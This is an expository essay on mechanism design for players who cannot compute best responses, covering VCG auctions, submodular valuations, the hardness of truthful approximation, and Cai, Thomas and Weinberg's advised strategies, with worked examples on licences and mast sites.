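# Mechanism design for players who cannot compute their best responses

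## Mechanisms, best responses and computational limits

Mechanism design is the study of rules for self-interested players. A government that sells radio licences, for instance, may want them to go to the firms that will make the most of them. But only the firms know what the licences are worth to them, and each firm will act in its own interest. The government can, however, choose the rules of the sale. A mechanism is a set of rules that maps the players' actions to an allocation and payments. Auctions are the standard case, and voting rules and course-assignment systems belong to the same family. The theory began in economics. Since the late 1990s, computer scientists have developed a branch called algorithmic mechanism design, which studies how much computation the rules require of the designer and the players, a question that earlier work mostly ignored.

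Most mechanism design theory assumes that each player finds their best action, but in many auctions nobody knows a fast way to do this. The designer then has to work out what share of the best possible outcome a mechanism can still guarantee, and what weaker assumption about behaviour would support that guarantee.

### Two licences and three bidders

Suppose the government has two licences, north and south, and three bidders with the following values in millions of dollars.

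| | North | South | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 | 4 | 9 |
| Ben | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Cleo | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Each row is a valuation, a player's private value for every bundle of items. An auction in which bidders value bundles as well as single items is a combinatorial auction. A player's utility is the value of the bundle received minus the payment, so Ana has a utility of 3 if she gets north for 4. Welfare is the sum of the players' values for what they receive. It excludes payments because they only transfer money from one party to another. The best allocation here gives north to Ana and south to Ben, for a welfare of 13. Giving both licences to Cleo yields 10, which is 77% of the optimum.

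A best response is an action that gives a player the highest utility, given what the others do. Take an auction of the north licence alone in which the highest bidder wins and pays the winning bid. If Cleo stays out and Ben bids 5, Ana's best response is to bid just over 5; if Ben bids 3, it is just over 3. Ana therefore has to guess what the others will bid. She would not have to guess if she had a dominant strategy, which is at least as good as any other strategy whatever the other players do.

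The second-price auction, or Vickrey auction, gives Ana a dominant strategy. The highest bidder still wins but pays the second-highest bid, so Ana's bid decides only whether she wins, and her rivals' bids set the price. Bidding 9 instead of her true value of 7 changes the result only when the best rival bid lies between 7 and 9, and then she pays more than the licence is worth to her. Bidding 6 changes the result only when the best rival bid lies between 6 and 7, and then she misses a licence she could have bought at a profit. So bidding 7 is dominant. Both 6 and 9 are dominated, because bidding 7 beats them in some situations and matches them in all the rest. An undominated strategy is one that no other strategy beats in this way. The survey *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design* (Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, 2019) uses this auction as its example of a design that is optimal in theory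 and simple enough to run.

A mechanism is truthful if reporting one's real valuation is optimal when the other players follow their prescribed strategies. The second-price auction meets a stricter standard, dominant-strategy truthfulness, under which reporting one's real valuation is optimal whatever the other players do.

### The VCG mechanism in numbers

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism extends the second-price idea to several items. Every bidder reports a full valuation. The mechanism picks the allocation with the highest reported welfare and charges each bidder the loss they impose on the others.

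With honest reports, Ana gets the north licence and Ben gets the south. Without Ana, the best allocation would give both licences to Cleo, who values the pair at 10. With Ana present, the others get a total value of only 6, all of it Ben's, so she pays the difference, 4. Without Ben, the others could also have had 10, and with him they get Ana's 7, so he pays 3. Cleo gets nothing and pays nothing. Ana and Ben each have a utility of 3.

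To see why Ana cannot gain by lying, write her utility for an arbitrary outcome $o$:

$$u_A(o) = v_A(o) - \big(10 - v_B(o) - v_C(o)\big) = v_A(o) + v_B(o) + v_C(o) - 10.$$

This is total welfare minus 10, and nothing Ana reports can change the 10. *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* (Nisan and Ronen, 2011) proves that, in general, a bidder's utility equals the total welfare, counted with that bidder's real valuation and the others' reported ones, plus a term the bidder cannot control. Ana therefore wants the allocation with the highest total welfare, as the designer does. If she overstates the pair's value as 14, she wins both licences, pays 10 for something worth 9 to her, and ends with a utility of −1. If she understates north's value as 3, Cleo wins both licences and Ana's utility is 0.

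The argument holds only if the allocation is exactly optimal. Ana does best by reporting honestly because the mechanism then maximizes the quantity she cares about. If the mechanism chose an allocation worth less than 13, she might do better with a false report that led it to a better one, so a mechanism that combines VCG payments with an approximate allocation rule is generally not truthful.

VCG has other weaknesses. It guarantees that honest bidding is optimal only for a bidder who acts under one name. Lehmann, Lehmann and Nisan (2002), in *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities*, repeat an example in which one bidder values a pair of items at 6 and a rival values the same pair at 5. If the first bidder bids honestly, they pay 5. If they instead pose as two people who each offer 4 for one of the items, they win both and pay 1 under each name. VCG also requires long reports,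 because a valuation over $m$ items has $2^m$ entries. Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen point out that each bidder would have to report about a thousand numbers for 10 items and about a million for 20.

### Polynomial time, NP-hardness and approximation

There are nine ways to hand out two licences among three bidders, but about $7 \times 10^{23}$ ways to hand out fifty. That is too many to try one by one, so a practical method would need a shortcut, if one exists. A method is usually considered feasible if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time is bounded by a fixed power of the input size $n$. When $n = 50$, a method that takes $n^3$ steps needs 125,000, while one that takes $2^n$ needs about $10^{15}$.

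P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if no method solves it in polynomial time on every input unless P = NP. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a given group is easy, but nobody knows how to find one significantly faster than by trying every group. Tens of thousands of other problems are equivalent to this one, so a fast method for any of them would yield fast methods for all.

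NP-hardness is weaker evidence of difficulty than it may seem. It depends on P and NP being different, which nobody has proved, although few experts doubt it. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, puts his confidence at 96%. NP-hardness also does not mean that a problem takes exponential time. The Exponential Time Hypothesis made that stronger claim about the worst case of satisfiability, the problem of whether some setting of the variables makes a logical formula true, but the hypothesis is false, as Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*. Finally, NP-hardness concerns the worst input. Software solves or closely approximates many practical instances of NP-complete problems (the hardest problems within NP), so Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), calls NP-completeness a starting point for trying other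 approaches. If an auction problem is NP-hard, its designer should not count on exact answers every time, but this does not imply that a particular bidder will fail on a particular day.

When a problem is too large to solve exactly, the designer can look for a fast method that guarantees some fraction of the highest possible welfare, even on the worst input. Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen give two arguments for accepting a guarantee as low as 50%. A mechanism with that guarantee may well reach 90% on typical inputs, and nobody can run the optimal mechanism on problems of that size anyway. The second argument is more persuasive, because the first depends on what typical inputs look like, which has to be checked case by case.

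### Classes of valuations

The best possible guarantee depends on how each bidder's values for different bundles relate to one another. The table lists nested classes of valuations, each containing the classes above it. Every example except the additive one belongs to its class but not to the class just above. Most of the examples come from Lehmann and colleagues.

| Class | Requirement | Example with three items |
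|---|---|---|
| Additive | A bundle is worth the sum of its items | Items worth 2, 2 and 4; all three worth 8 |
| Gross substitutes | A higher price for one item never lowers demand for another | Items worth 2, 2 and 4; a bundle is worth only its best item |
| Submodular | An item adds less, or no more, the more one already has | Items worth 2, 2 and 4; no bundle worth more than 4 |
| XOS | The valuation is the maximum of several additive ones | One or two items worth 2; all three worth 3 |
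| Subadditive | Two bundles together are worth no more than the sum of their separate values | One item worth 2, two worth 3, three worth 5 |

The submodular example, a buyer with a cap of 4, violates gross substitutes. At prices of 0, 1 and 2, the buyer prefers the first two items together, for a utility of 3. If the price of the first item rises to 2, the buyer switches to the third item alone. The buyer drops the second item, although its price has not changed, because it was attractive only together with the first. In the XOS example, the second item adds nothing and the third adds 1, so the gains do not keep shrinking and the valuation is not submodular. It is still XOS because it is the maximum of four additive valuations: three that put 2 on a single item and one that puts 1 on each. Cleo's valuation falls outside all the classes because she wants both licences or neither, which makes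 them complements.

When bidders have gross substitutes valuations, the designer can find the optimal allocation in polynomial time. Lehmann and colleagues describe a procedure from Kelso and Crawford that gets arbitrarily close to the optimum. The designer starts all prices at zero, asks each bidder for a favourite bundle, slightly raises the price of every item that more than one bidder wants, and stops when no such item is left. But with three or more items, gross substitutes valuations have measure zero in the space of valuations, because they require exact ties between certain numbers that a small disturbance breaks. Submodular valuations have positive measure and fit the ordinary economic assumption of diminishing returns. Lehmann and colleagues describe them as the first hard case.

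For submodular bidders, the same authors give a greedy method that always achieves at least half the optimal welfare. It takes the items in any order and gives each to the bidder for whom it adds the most value at that point. Suppose an item adds $p$ to the bidder who gets it. Assigning it reduces the most value that could still be added by at most $2p$. The recipient may now value the other items less, by at most $p$ altogether, and the bidder who would have had the item in the best allocation loses at most $p$, since it would have added no more there. Summing these reductions over all items shows that the optimum is at most twice the greedy welfare. The bound is tight. Suppose one bidder gets a value of 1 from either of two items, and no more from both, while another gets a value of 1 from the first item only. The greedy method may give the first item to the first bidder and end with a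 welfare of 1 where 2 was possible.

Better methods reach about 63%, and exceeding that is NP-hard, according to the review of earlier results in *Implementation in Advised Strategies* (Cai, Thomas and Weinberg, 2019). For XOS and wider classes, the best polynomial-time guarantee falls to roughly $1/\sqrt{m}$, or about a tenth with 100 items. These figures all assume honest bidders.

### Allocation, best response and equilibrium

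People who call an auction "computationally hard" may have any of three tasks in mind, and the tasks fall to different parties.

The designer's allocation problem is to divide the items to maximize welfare, given the valuations. Lehmann and colleagues show that this is NP-hard even with two bidders, by a reduction from the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the whole numbers in a list add up to exactly $t$. The reduction creates one item for each number. The first bidder values a bundle at the sum of its numbers, and the second values it at twice that sum, up to a maximum of $2t$. If all the numbers sum to $f$, welfare can reach $f + t$ only when the second bidder receives items whose numbers add up to exactly $t$. For example, with the numbers 3, 5 and 6 and a target of 9, giving the second bidder the 3 and the 6 yields 18 + 5 = 23, which is $f + t$. With a target of 10, no selection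 works, and the best welfare is 23 instead of 24. A designer who could always find the optimal allocation could therefore solve every subset-sum problem.

A player's best-response problem is to find the action with the highest utility, given the rules and the others' behaviour. Its difficulty has little to do with that of the allocation problem. Under VCG the designer faces an NP-hard problem while the bidder only has to report honestly. In other games the player's problem is the harder one. Halpern (2008), in *Computer Science and Game Theory*, counts the strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. There are $2^{2^n-1}$ strategies over $n$ rounds, or about two billion for five rounds. People use rules of thumb such as tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, instead of searching through all the strategies.

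Computing a Nash equilibrium, in which every player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies, can be hard even where computing a best response is easy. In a two-player game written out as a table of payoffs, a player who knows how the opponent mixes strategies only has to average each row's payoffs over that mixture and pick the row with the highest average. Finding two mixtures that are best responses to each other is complete for the class PPAD. Halpern reports the common belief that PPAD-complete problems have no polynomial-time solution but are easier than NP-complete ones. The difference arises because every finite game has an equilibrium, whereas a selection of numbers that adds up to $t$ may not exist. If the players could never compute an equilibrium, a welfare guarantee that holds only in equilibrium is of little use, even if each player responds perfectly to what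 the others happen to be doing.

### The demand query

A designer can avoid the allocation problem with very simple rules. The designer posts a price for each licence, and bidders arrive one at a time and buy any of the remaining licences they want at those prices. If north is priced at 4 and south at 3, and Ana arrives first, she takes north, which gives her a utility of 3, compared with 1 for south and 2 for both. Ben then takes south, and welfare is 13.

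The seller computed almost nothing, but Ana had to answer a demand query by finding the bundle that gave her the highest utility at the stated item prices. With two items, she compared three bundles and the option of buying nothing. With 50 items, there are about $10^{15}$ bundles, and answering the query is NP-hard for buyers with submodular valuations.

The puzzle about sums shows where the difficulty comes from. Take a buyer whose items have the values 3, 5 and 6, with a cap of $t$ on the value of any bundle, and set each price at half the item's value. A bundle whose items add up to $x$ gives a utility of $\min(x, t) - x/2$. This rises until $x$ reaches $t$ and falls afterwards, so the buyer gets the highest conceivable utility, $t/2$, only if some bundle adds up to exactly $t$. The seller has handed the buyer the same puzzle that made the allocation problem hard. (For modest whole numbers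 this particular puzzle is easy, because one can keep a list of the totals reachable so far. It is hard when the numbers have many digits, and submodular valuations in general offer no such list.)

Cai and colleagues point out that a posted-price mechanism is truthful only if buyers find their best bundles, which requires someone to solve an NP-hard problem. Even guaranteeing a bundle whose utility is close to the best can be NP-hard.

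Much of the literature nevertheless assumes that buyers can answer demand queries. *Combinatorial Auctions via Posted Prices* (2014) does so because the answers capture the most basic decision a buyer faces in a market with item prices. That description is fair, but it is a strong assumption that buyers can make this decision. The natural alternative is a value query, which asks only what a given bundle is worth. *Mechanism Design for Perturbation Stable Combinatorial Auctions* (2020) notes that demand queries are strictly more powerful. A modest number of them can simulate a value query, but replacing them with value queries can require exponentially more communication. The gap also affects welfare guarantees. For honest subadditive bidders, Cai and colleagues put the best guarantee at half the optimum if only communication is limited, against roughly $1/\sqrt{m}$ of the optimum in polynomial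 time.

### Bounded rationality and the cost of a wrong assumption

Herbert Simon questioned whether people can calculate perfectly before complexity theory existed. His 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* described the "economic man" of standard theory as someone with ample knowledge, stable preferences and enough skill in computation to find the best option available. Simon thought this assumed too much, because such a person has to attach a definite payoff to every possible outcome, rank all the outcomes consistently, and either know which outcome each action brings or assign probabilities to the possible outcomes. He saw no evidence that people do this, or could, in choices of any complexity. He proposed treating limits on computation as constraints on choice, just as an animal's top speed limits where it can run.

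In Simon's alternative, which economists now call bounded rationality, people consider only some of their options and look for a satisfactory one. For example, someone selling a house decides that $15,000 is acceptable and takes an offer that meets it. Chess players similarly look for a line of play that leads to a clearly won position. Simon estimated that eight moves by each side allow about $10^{24}$ legal sequences, and found that in two positions he tried, this kind of search cut the number examined to fewer than 100.

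Simon's evidence, two chess positions and some introspection, is thin, and he presented his simplifications as based on casual observation. For an auction designer, the larger problem is that a "satisfactory" choice doesn't guarantee any minimum level of welfare. A bidder's aspiration level might be high or low, and the search might find nothing that meets it. To prove such a guarantee, the designer needs a precise limit on how much worse than the best response a player's choice can be.

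The designer's choice of statement matters a great deal, because a welfare guarantee sets a minimum level of welfare only if the players behave as it assumes. If Ana mistakenly buys both licences at the earlier posted prices of 4 and 3, her utility is 2 instead of 3, but Ben finds nothing left and welfare drops from 13 to 9. If the south licence were worth 600 to Ben, the same mistake would still lower Ana's utility by only 1, but welfare would fall from 607 to 9, about 1.5% of the optimum. A theorem that assumes exact best responses is still true but doesn't apply here, and you can't tell from its statement whether the loss will be 1% or 98%. Assuming too little cleverness is also risky. Nisan and Ronen warn that bidders who misreport their valuations for their own gain are likely to damage welfare severely.

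With two licences, Ana had only three bundles to compare and chose the wrong one, an ordinary error like misreading a price or mistyping a bid. A computational limit is a failure to find the best of a huge number of options. It disappears when there are few items, affects software as much as people, and can be eased by a better algorithm. Ordinary errors occur even in a second-price auction for a single item, where there is nothing to compute. Cai and colleagues make a useful distinction here. A buyer can sensibly ignore the bundle that a standard algorithm recommends if another method has found a better one, but NP-hardness is no excuse for having the recommended bundle in hand and taking one with lower utility. A designer can therefore assume that buyers do at least as well as a known fast algorithm without assuming that they solve hard problems. This assumption still rules out ordinary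 errors, so a designer who expects them needs a different one.

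## One buyer who may take any k items for free

A player's choice can be hard even when there are no rivals and no prices. Suppose a city owns $m$ mast sites and lets one broadcaster choose any $k$ of them to use for free. The broadcaster's utility and the welfare both equal its value for those sites, so the city and the broadcaster want the same outcome. Cai and colleagues call this mechanism Set-For-Free. It is the one-player case of a combinatorial public project, in which a planner picks $k$ items for all the players to share.

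Let the broadcaster's value be the number of regions its masts reach. This is a coverage valuation, and it is submodular because a region reached by two masts counts only once. Suppose there are four sites, six regions and $k = 2$. Site A reaches regions 1 to 4, B reaches 1, 2 and 5, C reaches 3, 4 and 6, and D reaches 1 and 2. The best pair is B and C, which reaches all six regions.

Here the broadcaster has six pairs to compare. If it could take 50 sites out of 1,000, it would have about $10^{85}$ sets to compare. Finding the best set is NP-hard, because doing so would also settle whether any $k$ sites reach every region, which is itself an NP-hard question. The difficulty comes from the overlaps between sites. The buyer with a cap on total value faced a hard problem about sums at posted prices, but when the items are free it can just take the $k$ most valuable ones.

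A greedy method does fairly well. It starts with the site that reaches the most regions and then keeps adding the site that reaches the most new ones. In the example, it takes A, which reaches 4 regions, and then either B or C, which each add one more, for a total of 5 regions, or 83% of the optimum.

For any submodular valuation, greedy guarantees at least $1 - 1/e$ of the optimum, about 63%, by an analysis that Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher published in 1978. Suppose greedy has reached a value of $g$ and the best set is worth $\text{OPT}$. Adding all $k$ items of the best set would raise the value to at least $\text{OPT}$. Because the valuation is submodular, the gains from adding those items one at a time to the current set sum to at least $\text{OPT} - g$, so at least one of them adds $(\text{OPT} - g)/k$ or more. Greedy's next item adds no less than that. Each step therefore closes at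 least $1/k$ of the remaining gap, and after $k$ steps the gap is at most

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{k}\right)^k \text{OPT} \le \tfrac{1}{e}\,\text{OPT}.$$

With $k = 2$ the guarantee is 75%, or 4.5 of the 6 regions, so 5 is the worst result the bound allows here. No polynomial-time method can guarantee more than $1 - 1/e$ in general unless P = NP.

### Why fast truthful mechanisms do so much worse

The city could run the greedy method itself, after asking the broadcaster which regions each site reaches. If the broadcaster answers honestly, it gets A and B, worth 5. If it claims that A reaches nothing, the city picks B and C, and the broadcaster gets 6. The mechanism is therefore not truthful, although in this case the lie also raises welfare to its maximum.

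Papadimitriou, Schapira and Singer (2008), in *On the hardness of being truthful*, introduced combinatorial public projects and showed that, for any $\varepsilon > 0$, no polynomial-time truthful mechanism guarantees a fraction $1/m^{1/2-\varepsilon}$ of the optimum with $m$ items. This fraction is roughly $1/\sqrt{m}$, or about 1% with 10,000 items, whereas the greedy algorithm guarantees 63%. *Limitations of randomized mechanisms for combinatorial auctions* (2011) describes this as the first example of such a dramatic gap.

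The gap is just as wide with one player as with the two in their theorem, so it does not depend on conflict between players. Cai and colleagues credit this result to a separate 2008 paper by Schapira and Singer. Buchfuhrer (2011), in *Limits on Computationally Efficient VCG-Based Mechanisms for Combinatorial Auctions and Public Projects*, proves the one-player result for coverage valuations in which every region is worth the same amount.

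In his proof, a truthful mechanism for one buyer must charge a single price for each set, because if two reports led to the same set at different payments, the buyer would always send the cheaper report. The mechanism therefore amounts to a menu of sets with prices, and it must give the buyer the entry with the highest utility. Otherwise, the buyer could gain by sending a report that leads to that entry. Greedy can output any set of $k$ items, depending on the report, so its menu includes all of those sets, and to be truthful it would have to find the best one.

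A designer can make the exact choice easy by shortening the menu. With 10,000 items and $k = 100$, the designer could divide the items into 100 bundles of 100 and let the buyer take one. The best bundle is worth at least a hundredth of all the items together, so this truthful mechanism guarantees at least 1% of the value of the best 100 items. To see why it is hard to do much better, suppose the buyer wants 100 particular items, each worth 1, and none of the others. A fixed bundle of 100 contains, on average, one item the buyer wants. A menu that does much better for every possible buyer of this kind needs exponentially many entries.

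Finding the best entry on a menu that large is again a hard problem. The Sauer–Shelah lemma, a result in combinatorics, implies that every combination of items from some sizeable group appears on the menu, filled up to $k$ with other items. A mechanism that always finds the best entry could then solve any covering problem of that smaller size. Prices on the entries don't change this, since multiplying the buyer's values by a large enough number makes the prices irrelevant. The lemma shows that the group exists but not how to find it, so Buchfuhrer's conclusion holds unless NP ⊆ P/poly. That would mean that polynomial-size circuits, designed separately for each input length, could solve every problem in NP. Most researchers consider this about as unlikely as P = NP.

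The result depends on whether the mechanism must allocate exactly $k$ items. Buchfuhrer's theorem covers deterministic mechanisms that must. Dughmi (2011), in *A Truthful Randomized Mechanism for Combinatorial Public Projects via Convex Optimization*, achieves $1 - 1/e$ for coverage valuations with a mechanism that draws the set by lottery and may choose fewer than $k$ items. It is truthful in expectation, meaning that honesty maximizes the buyer's average utility over the draws. For an algorithm with honest input, "at most $k$" and "exactly $k$" are the same problem, because an extra item never lowers the value, as *An Impossibility Result for Truthful Combinatorial Auctions with Submodular Valuations* (2010) points out. Yet Dobzinski and Vondrák (2012), in *The Computational Complexity of Truthfulness in Combinatorial Auctions*, prove that under "exactly $k$" even lotteries cannot guarantee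 any constant fraction, again unless NP ⊆ P/poly. Allowing fewer than $k$ items thus raises the guarantee from near zero to 63% without changing the best achievable welfare, so the low figure probably reflects the definition of truthfulness more than anything about the buyer.

Buchfuhrer identifies a similar problem. A mechanism must run in polynomial time, but a profitable lie counts against it even if nobody could find that lie in polynomial time. He considers two repairs and rejects both. The first counts only the lies that some polynomial-time algorithm finds, but then an algorithm that stores a single lie for a single input would disqualify the mechanism. The second calls a mechanism truthful if no polynomial-time algorithm finds a profitable lie on every input where one exists, but a mechanism that is easy to cheat on typical inputs might meet this definition.

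His own remedy is to let the mechanism ask players which $k$ items they would choose at given prices. With one buyer and zero prices, this is Set-For-Free, which is truthful and optimal if the buyer can answer. With two coverage players, VCG-based mechanisms cannot achieve an approximation ratio much better than $1/\sqrt{m}$, even when both players answer these questions correctly.

### Advice

Cai and colleagues keep Set-For-Free but make the weaker assumption that the buyer chooses a set worth at least as much as the one a greedy algorithm would choose.

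To state this for mechanisms in general, let $v$ be a player's valuation, $x$ the current state of the mechanism and $a$ the action the player plans to take there. Advice is a function $A(v, x, a)$ that returns an action. A strategy $s$ specifies an action $s(x)$ for every state, so applying the advice in every state turns $s$ into a new strategy,

$$s^A(x) = A\big(v, x, s(x)\big).$$

The advice is useful if it meets two conditions for every valuation and every strategy:

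1. Either $s^A = s$, or $s^A$ dominates $s$.
2. Applying the advice twice gives the same result as applying it once: $(s^A)^A = s^A$.

A player follows the advice if $s^A = s$, meaning that the advice would not change the player's strategy. Under implementation in advised strategies, a mechanism guarantees a fraction $\alpha$ of the optimum if there is useful advice such that, for all valuations, welfare is at least $\alpha$ times the optimum whenever every player follows the advice. The guarantee is polynomial-time if both the mechanism and the advice run in polynomial time. Cai and colleagues show that implementation in advised strategies is essentially equivalent to an older concept, algorithmic implementation, which its inventors used for an ascending auction.

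Set-For-Free has only one state in which the buyer acts, so a strategy is just a set $S$. The advice computes the greedy set $G$ and returns

$$A(v, S) = \begin{cases} S & \text{if } v(S) \ge v(G), \\ G & \text{if } v(S) < v(G). \end{cases}$$

A buyer who follows the advice gets a set worth at least $v(G)$, and hence at least $1 - 1/e$ of the optimum. For the four mast sites, the advice works as follows.

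| Planned pair | Regions reached | Value | Advice returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | 1 to 6 | 6 | B and C |
| A and B | 1 to 5 | 5 | A and B |
| A and C | 1 to 4, 6 | 5 | A and C |
| C and D | 1 to 4, 6 | 5 | C and D |
| A and D | 1 to 4 | 4 | A and B |
| B and D | 1, 2, 5 | 3 | A and B |

Only a buyer who takes A and D, or B and D, goes against the advice. The other four pairs follow it, although taking B and C dominates the other five choices. A guarantee for undominated strategies would be of little use here because it would cover only buyers who find the best pair, which in large cases means solving the NP-hard problem.

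The table also shows why the advice takes the buyer's plan as an input. Recommending A and B to everyone would be bad advice for a buyer who had already found B and C.

If the buyer's own plan ties with the greedy pair, the advice must return the buyer's plan. C and D is worth 5, the same as the greedy pair, A and B. Replacing it with A and B would break the first condition, because the advice would return a different strategy that is no better. The rule matters most when a valuation has two best sets. Advice that broke ties the other way could then replace a buyer's optimal plan with a different one, and the buyer could rationally refuse the change.

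The second condition rules out advice that improves a plan in small steps. Suppose the advice swapped one site at a time, changing B and D to A and D the first time it was applied and to A and B the second time. With many items, such a chain could be exponentially long, and a buyer who kept applying the advice might never reach the end.

### Would a sensible buyer ignore the advice?

Cai and colleagues argue that their assumption is reasonable but do not test it on people. It is hard to dispute for a buyer who is aware of both sets. Nobody who wants more regions and sees that A and B together reach five would insist on A and D.

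Distrust of the designer is also a weak objection. The buyer can count the regions in two sets and keep the one with more without believing that greedy is a good algorithm or knowing about its 63% guarantee. The buyer may reasonably hesitate to enter a full valuation into the designer's software, especially before another sale, but can run the same algorithm privately, since the mechanism needs only the final choice.

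Ignorance is a more serious problem. The formal definition requires that fast advice exist, but not that the buyer know about it. Someone who picks A and D without knowing about the greedy method has missed an improvement, but doesn't seem irrational. The buyer in Simon's model, who stops at the first satisfactory option, might be content with four regions and never look further. A designer can fix much of this by publishing the algorithm or, better, by building it into the form where the buyer enters a choice, so that a better set appears before the choice is final. The designer then assumes that buyers accept an improvement shown on the screen, which is far more plausible than assuming that they look for one.

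Even so, the software needs the buyer's valuation. Choosing 50 sites out of 1,000 by the greedy method takes nearly 49,000 evaluations. A program with a coverage map can do this easily, but a person judging one combination a minute would need over 800 hours. Polynomial time is a reasonable standard of "fast" only for buyers who can write down their values in a form a computer can use. If the buyer's figures are rough estimates, the buyer may also sincerely prefer the less valuable of two sets.

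With a single buyer, small mistakes do little damage. A buyer who picks a set worth 90% of the greedy one still gets at least 57% of the optimum, because welfare equals the buyer's utility. A buyer who ignores the advice could end up with almost nothing, but no one else is worse off. With several buyers, one buyer's small mistake can greatly harm the others, as Ana's did, so advice at posted prices has to protect welfare while guaranteeing each buyer only a gain in utility.

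## Posted prices when the favourite bundle is hard to find

In a posted-price auction, such as the sale of the two licences, buyers arrive in turn and take any of the remaining items at the stated prices. The seller may change the prices between buyers, but buyers cannot affect their own prices. A buyer who can find the bundle with the highest utility therefore has no reason to take any other. However, finding that bundle is NP-hard for buyers with submodular valuations.

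### What exact answers would achieve

Truthful polynomial-time mechanisms do badly with submodular buyers. Dobzinski and Vondrák prove that, for any $\varepsilon > 0$, no such deterministic mechanism guarantees a fraction $1/m^{1/2-\varepsilon}$ of the optimum unless NP = RP, meaning that every problem in NP has a fast randomized algorithm. *Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions* (Ron, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) reports essentially the same limit for randomized mechanisms. The limit is the same as for public projects, and algorithms given honest input again reach 63% of the optimum.

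To prove this, Dobzinski and Vondrák fix the valuations of every buyer but one, so that the mechanism again has to find the remaining buyer's best entry on a menu of priced bundles. If the mechanism beats the limit, that menu is sometimes exponentially long. For such a menu, they construct a submodular valuation under which many bundles are worth $kt - 1/m^4$, for some numbers $k$ and $t$, while bundles that encode a solution to a logical formula are worth $kt$. To find the best entry, the mechanism has to solve the formula. Missing the extra $1/m^4$ would hardly affect the buyer or welfare, but the mechanism would no longer be truthful.

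The limit does not apply if buyers answer demand queries exactly, because the buyers, not the seller, then search for the best entry. In 2006 the best guarantee under this assumption was a constant multiple of $1/\log^2 m$, and by 2016 it was a constant multiple of $1/\sqrt{\log m}$. *Improved Truthful Mechanisms for Combinatorial Auctions with Submodular Bidders* (Assadi and Singla, 2019) raised it to a constant multiple of $1/(\log\log m)^3$. All these mechanisms sell at posted prices. The demand queries they depend on are also hard to answer in some newer markets. *Data Auctions for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) studies the sale of data that a language model can look up before it answers, and proves that no polynomial-time method can answer the buyers' demand queries unless P = NP.

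### Why an approximate answer is hard too

Even finding a bundle with half the highest utility can be NP-hard. Cai and colleagues cite a result by Feige and Jozeph that, for any $\varepsilon > 0$, it is NP-hard to guarantee a submodular buyer even a fraction $1/m^{1-\varepsilon}$ of the highest utility.

An example with mast sites shows why the favourite bundle can be hard to find. Let each site stand for a person and each region for a friendship between two people, so a site reaches the regions for that person's friendships. Suppose each site's price is the number of regions it reaches, minus 0.01. A buyer who picks a group of mutual strangers gets a utility of 0.01 per person. Each friendship within the group lowers the utility by 1, because the buyer pays twice for a region that both sites reach. The highest utility is therefore 0.01 times the size of the largest group of mutual strangers.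 Finding that group is the Facebook problem with friends and strangers swapped, and it is NP-hard to guarantee even a group $1/m^{1-\varepsilon}$ times as large.

A good algorithm for dividing items between buyers can also fail to find a buyer a good bundle. Cai and colleagues point out that answering a demand query is the same as optimally dividing the items between the buyer and an imaginary rival who values each item at its price. Suppose that 10,000 items cost 1 each and the buyer values each at 2, up to a cap of 200. The best division gives the buyer 100 items, for a utility of 100 and a joint value of 10,100. Giving everything to the rival yields 10,000, which is 99% of the optimum, but leaves the buyer with nothing.

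In the construction with friends, the buyer's profit is a tiny difference between a large value and a large price. Slightly higher prices would wipe it out. Cai and colleagues therefore compare the buyer's utility with the best utility available at higher prices. For numbers $c$ and $d$ between 0 and 1, a $(c,d)$-approximate demand oracle is an algorithm that returns a set $S$ with

$$v(S) - p(S) \ge c \cdot \max_T \left\{ v(T) - \frac{p(T)}{d} \right\},$$

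where $p(S)$ is the total price of the items in $S$. The buyer pays the actual prices, while the benchmark on the right uses prices divided by $d$. With $d = 1/2$, the benchmark is the best utility at doubled prices. With $c = d = 1$, the oracle answers the demand query exactly.

### Buying only at twice the price

For submodular buyers, a simple rule achieves $c = d = 1/2$. The buyer goes through the items in any order and buys each item that adds at least twice its price to the value of the items already bought.

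In this example, the earlier mast sites A, B and C now cost 1.5, 1.2 and 1.2. Site A reaches regions 1 to 4, B reaches regions 1, 2 and 5, and C reaches regions 3, 4 and 6.

| Bundle | Value | Price | Utility | Utility at doubled prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| B | 3 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| C | 3 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| A and B | 5 | 2.7 | 2.3 | −0.4 |
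| A and C | 5 | 2.7 | 2.3 | −0.4 |
| B and C | 6 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| A, B and C | 6 | 3.9 | 2.1 | −1.8 |

The rule buys A, because its value of 4 is more than twice its price of 1.5. B and C would then each add only one region, which is less than twice their price of 1.2, so the rule skips both and ends with a utility of 2.5. As before, the advice replaces the buyer's own plan only with something better, so only two choices follow it. One is A alone, and the other is the best set, B and C, which has a utility of 3.6. The order of the items matters, because if the rule starts with B, it buys B and C, and then only the best set follows the advice.

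The formal guarantee is much weaker than this. The benchmark is 1.2, so the oracle only has to deliver a utility of 0.6, which every nonempty bundle in the table provides. The welfare results below require only this lower utility, so they also cover a buyer who ignores the advice and takes B alone.

Cai and colleagues prove the guarantee by induction on the number of items. If the rule buys the set $S$, the claim is that every set $O$ satisfies

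$$v(S) - p(S) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}v(O) - p(O).$$

With a single item, a buyer following the rule buys it if its value is at least twice its price, and the claim holds. If the buyer does not buy it, the claim still holds because the left side is 0 and the right side is at most 0.

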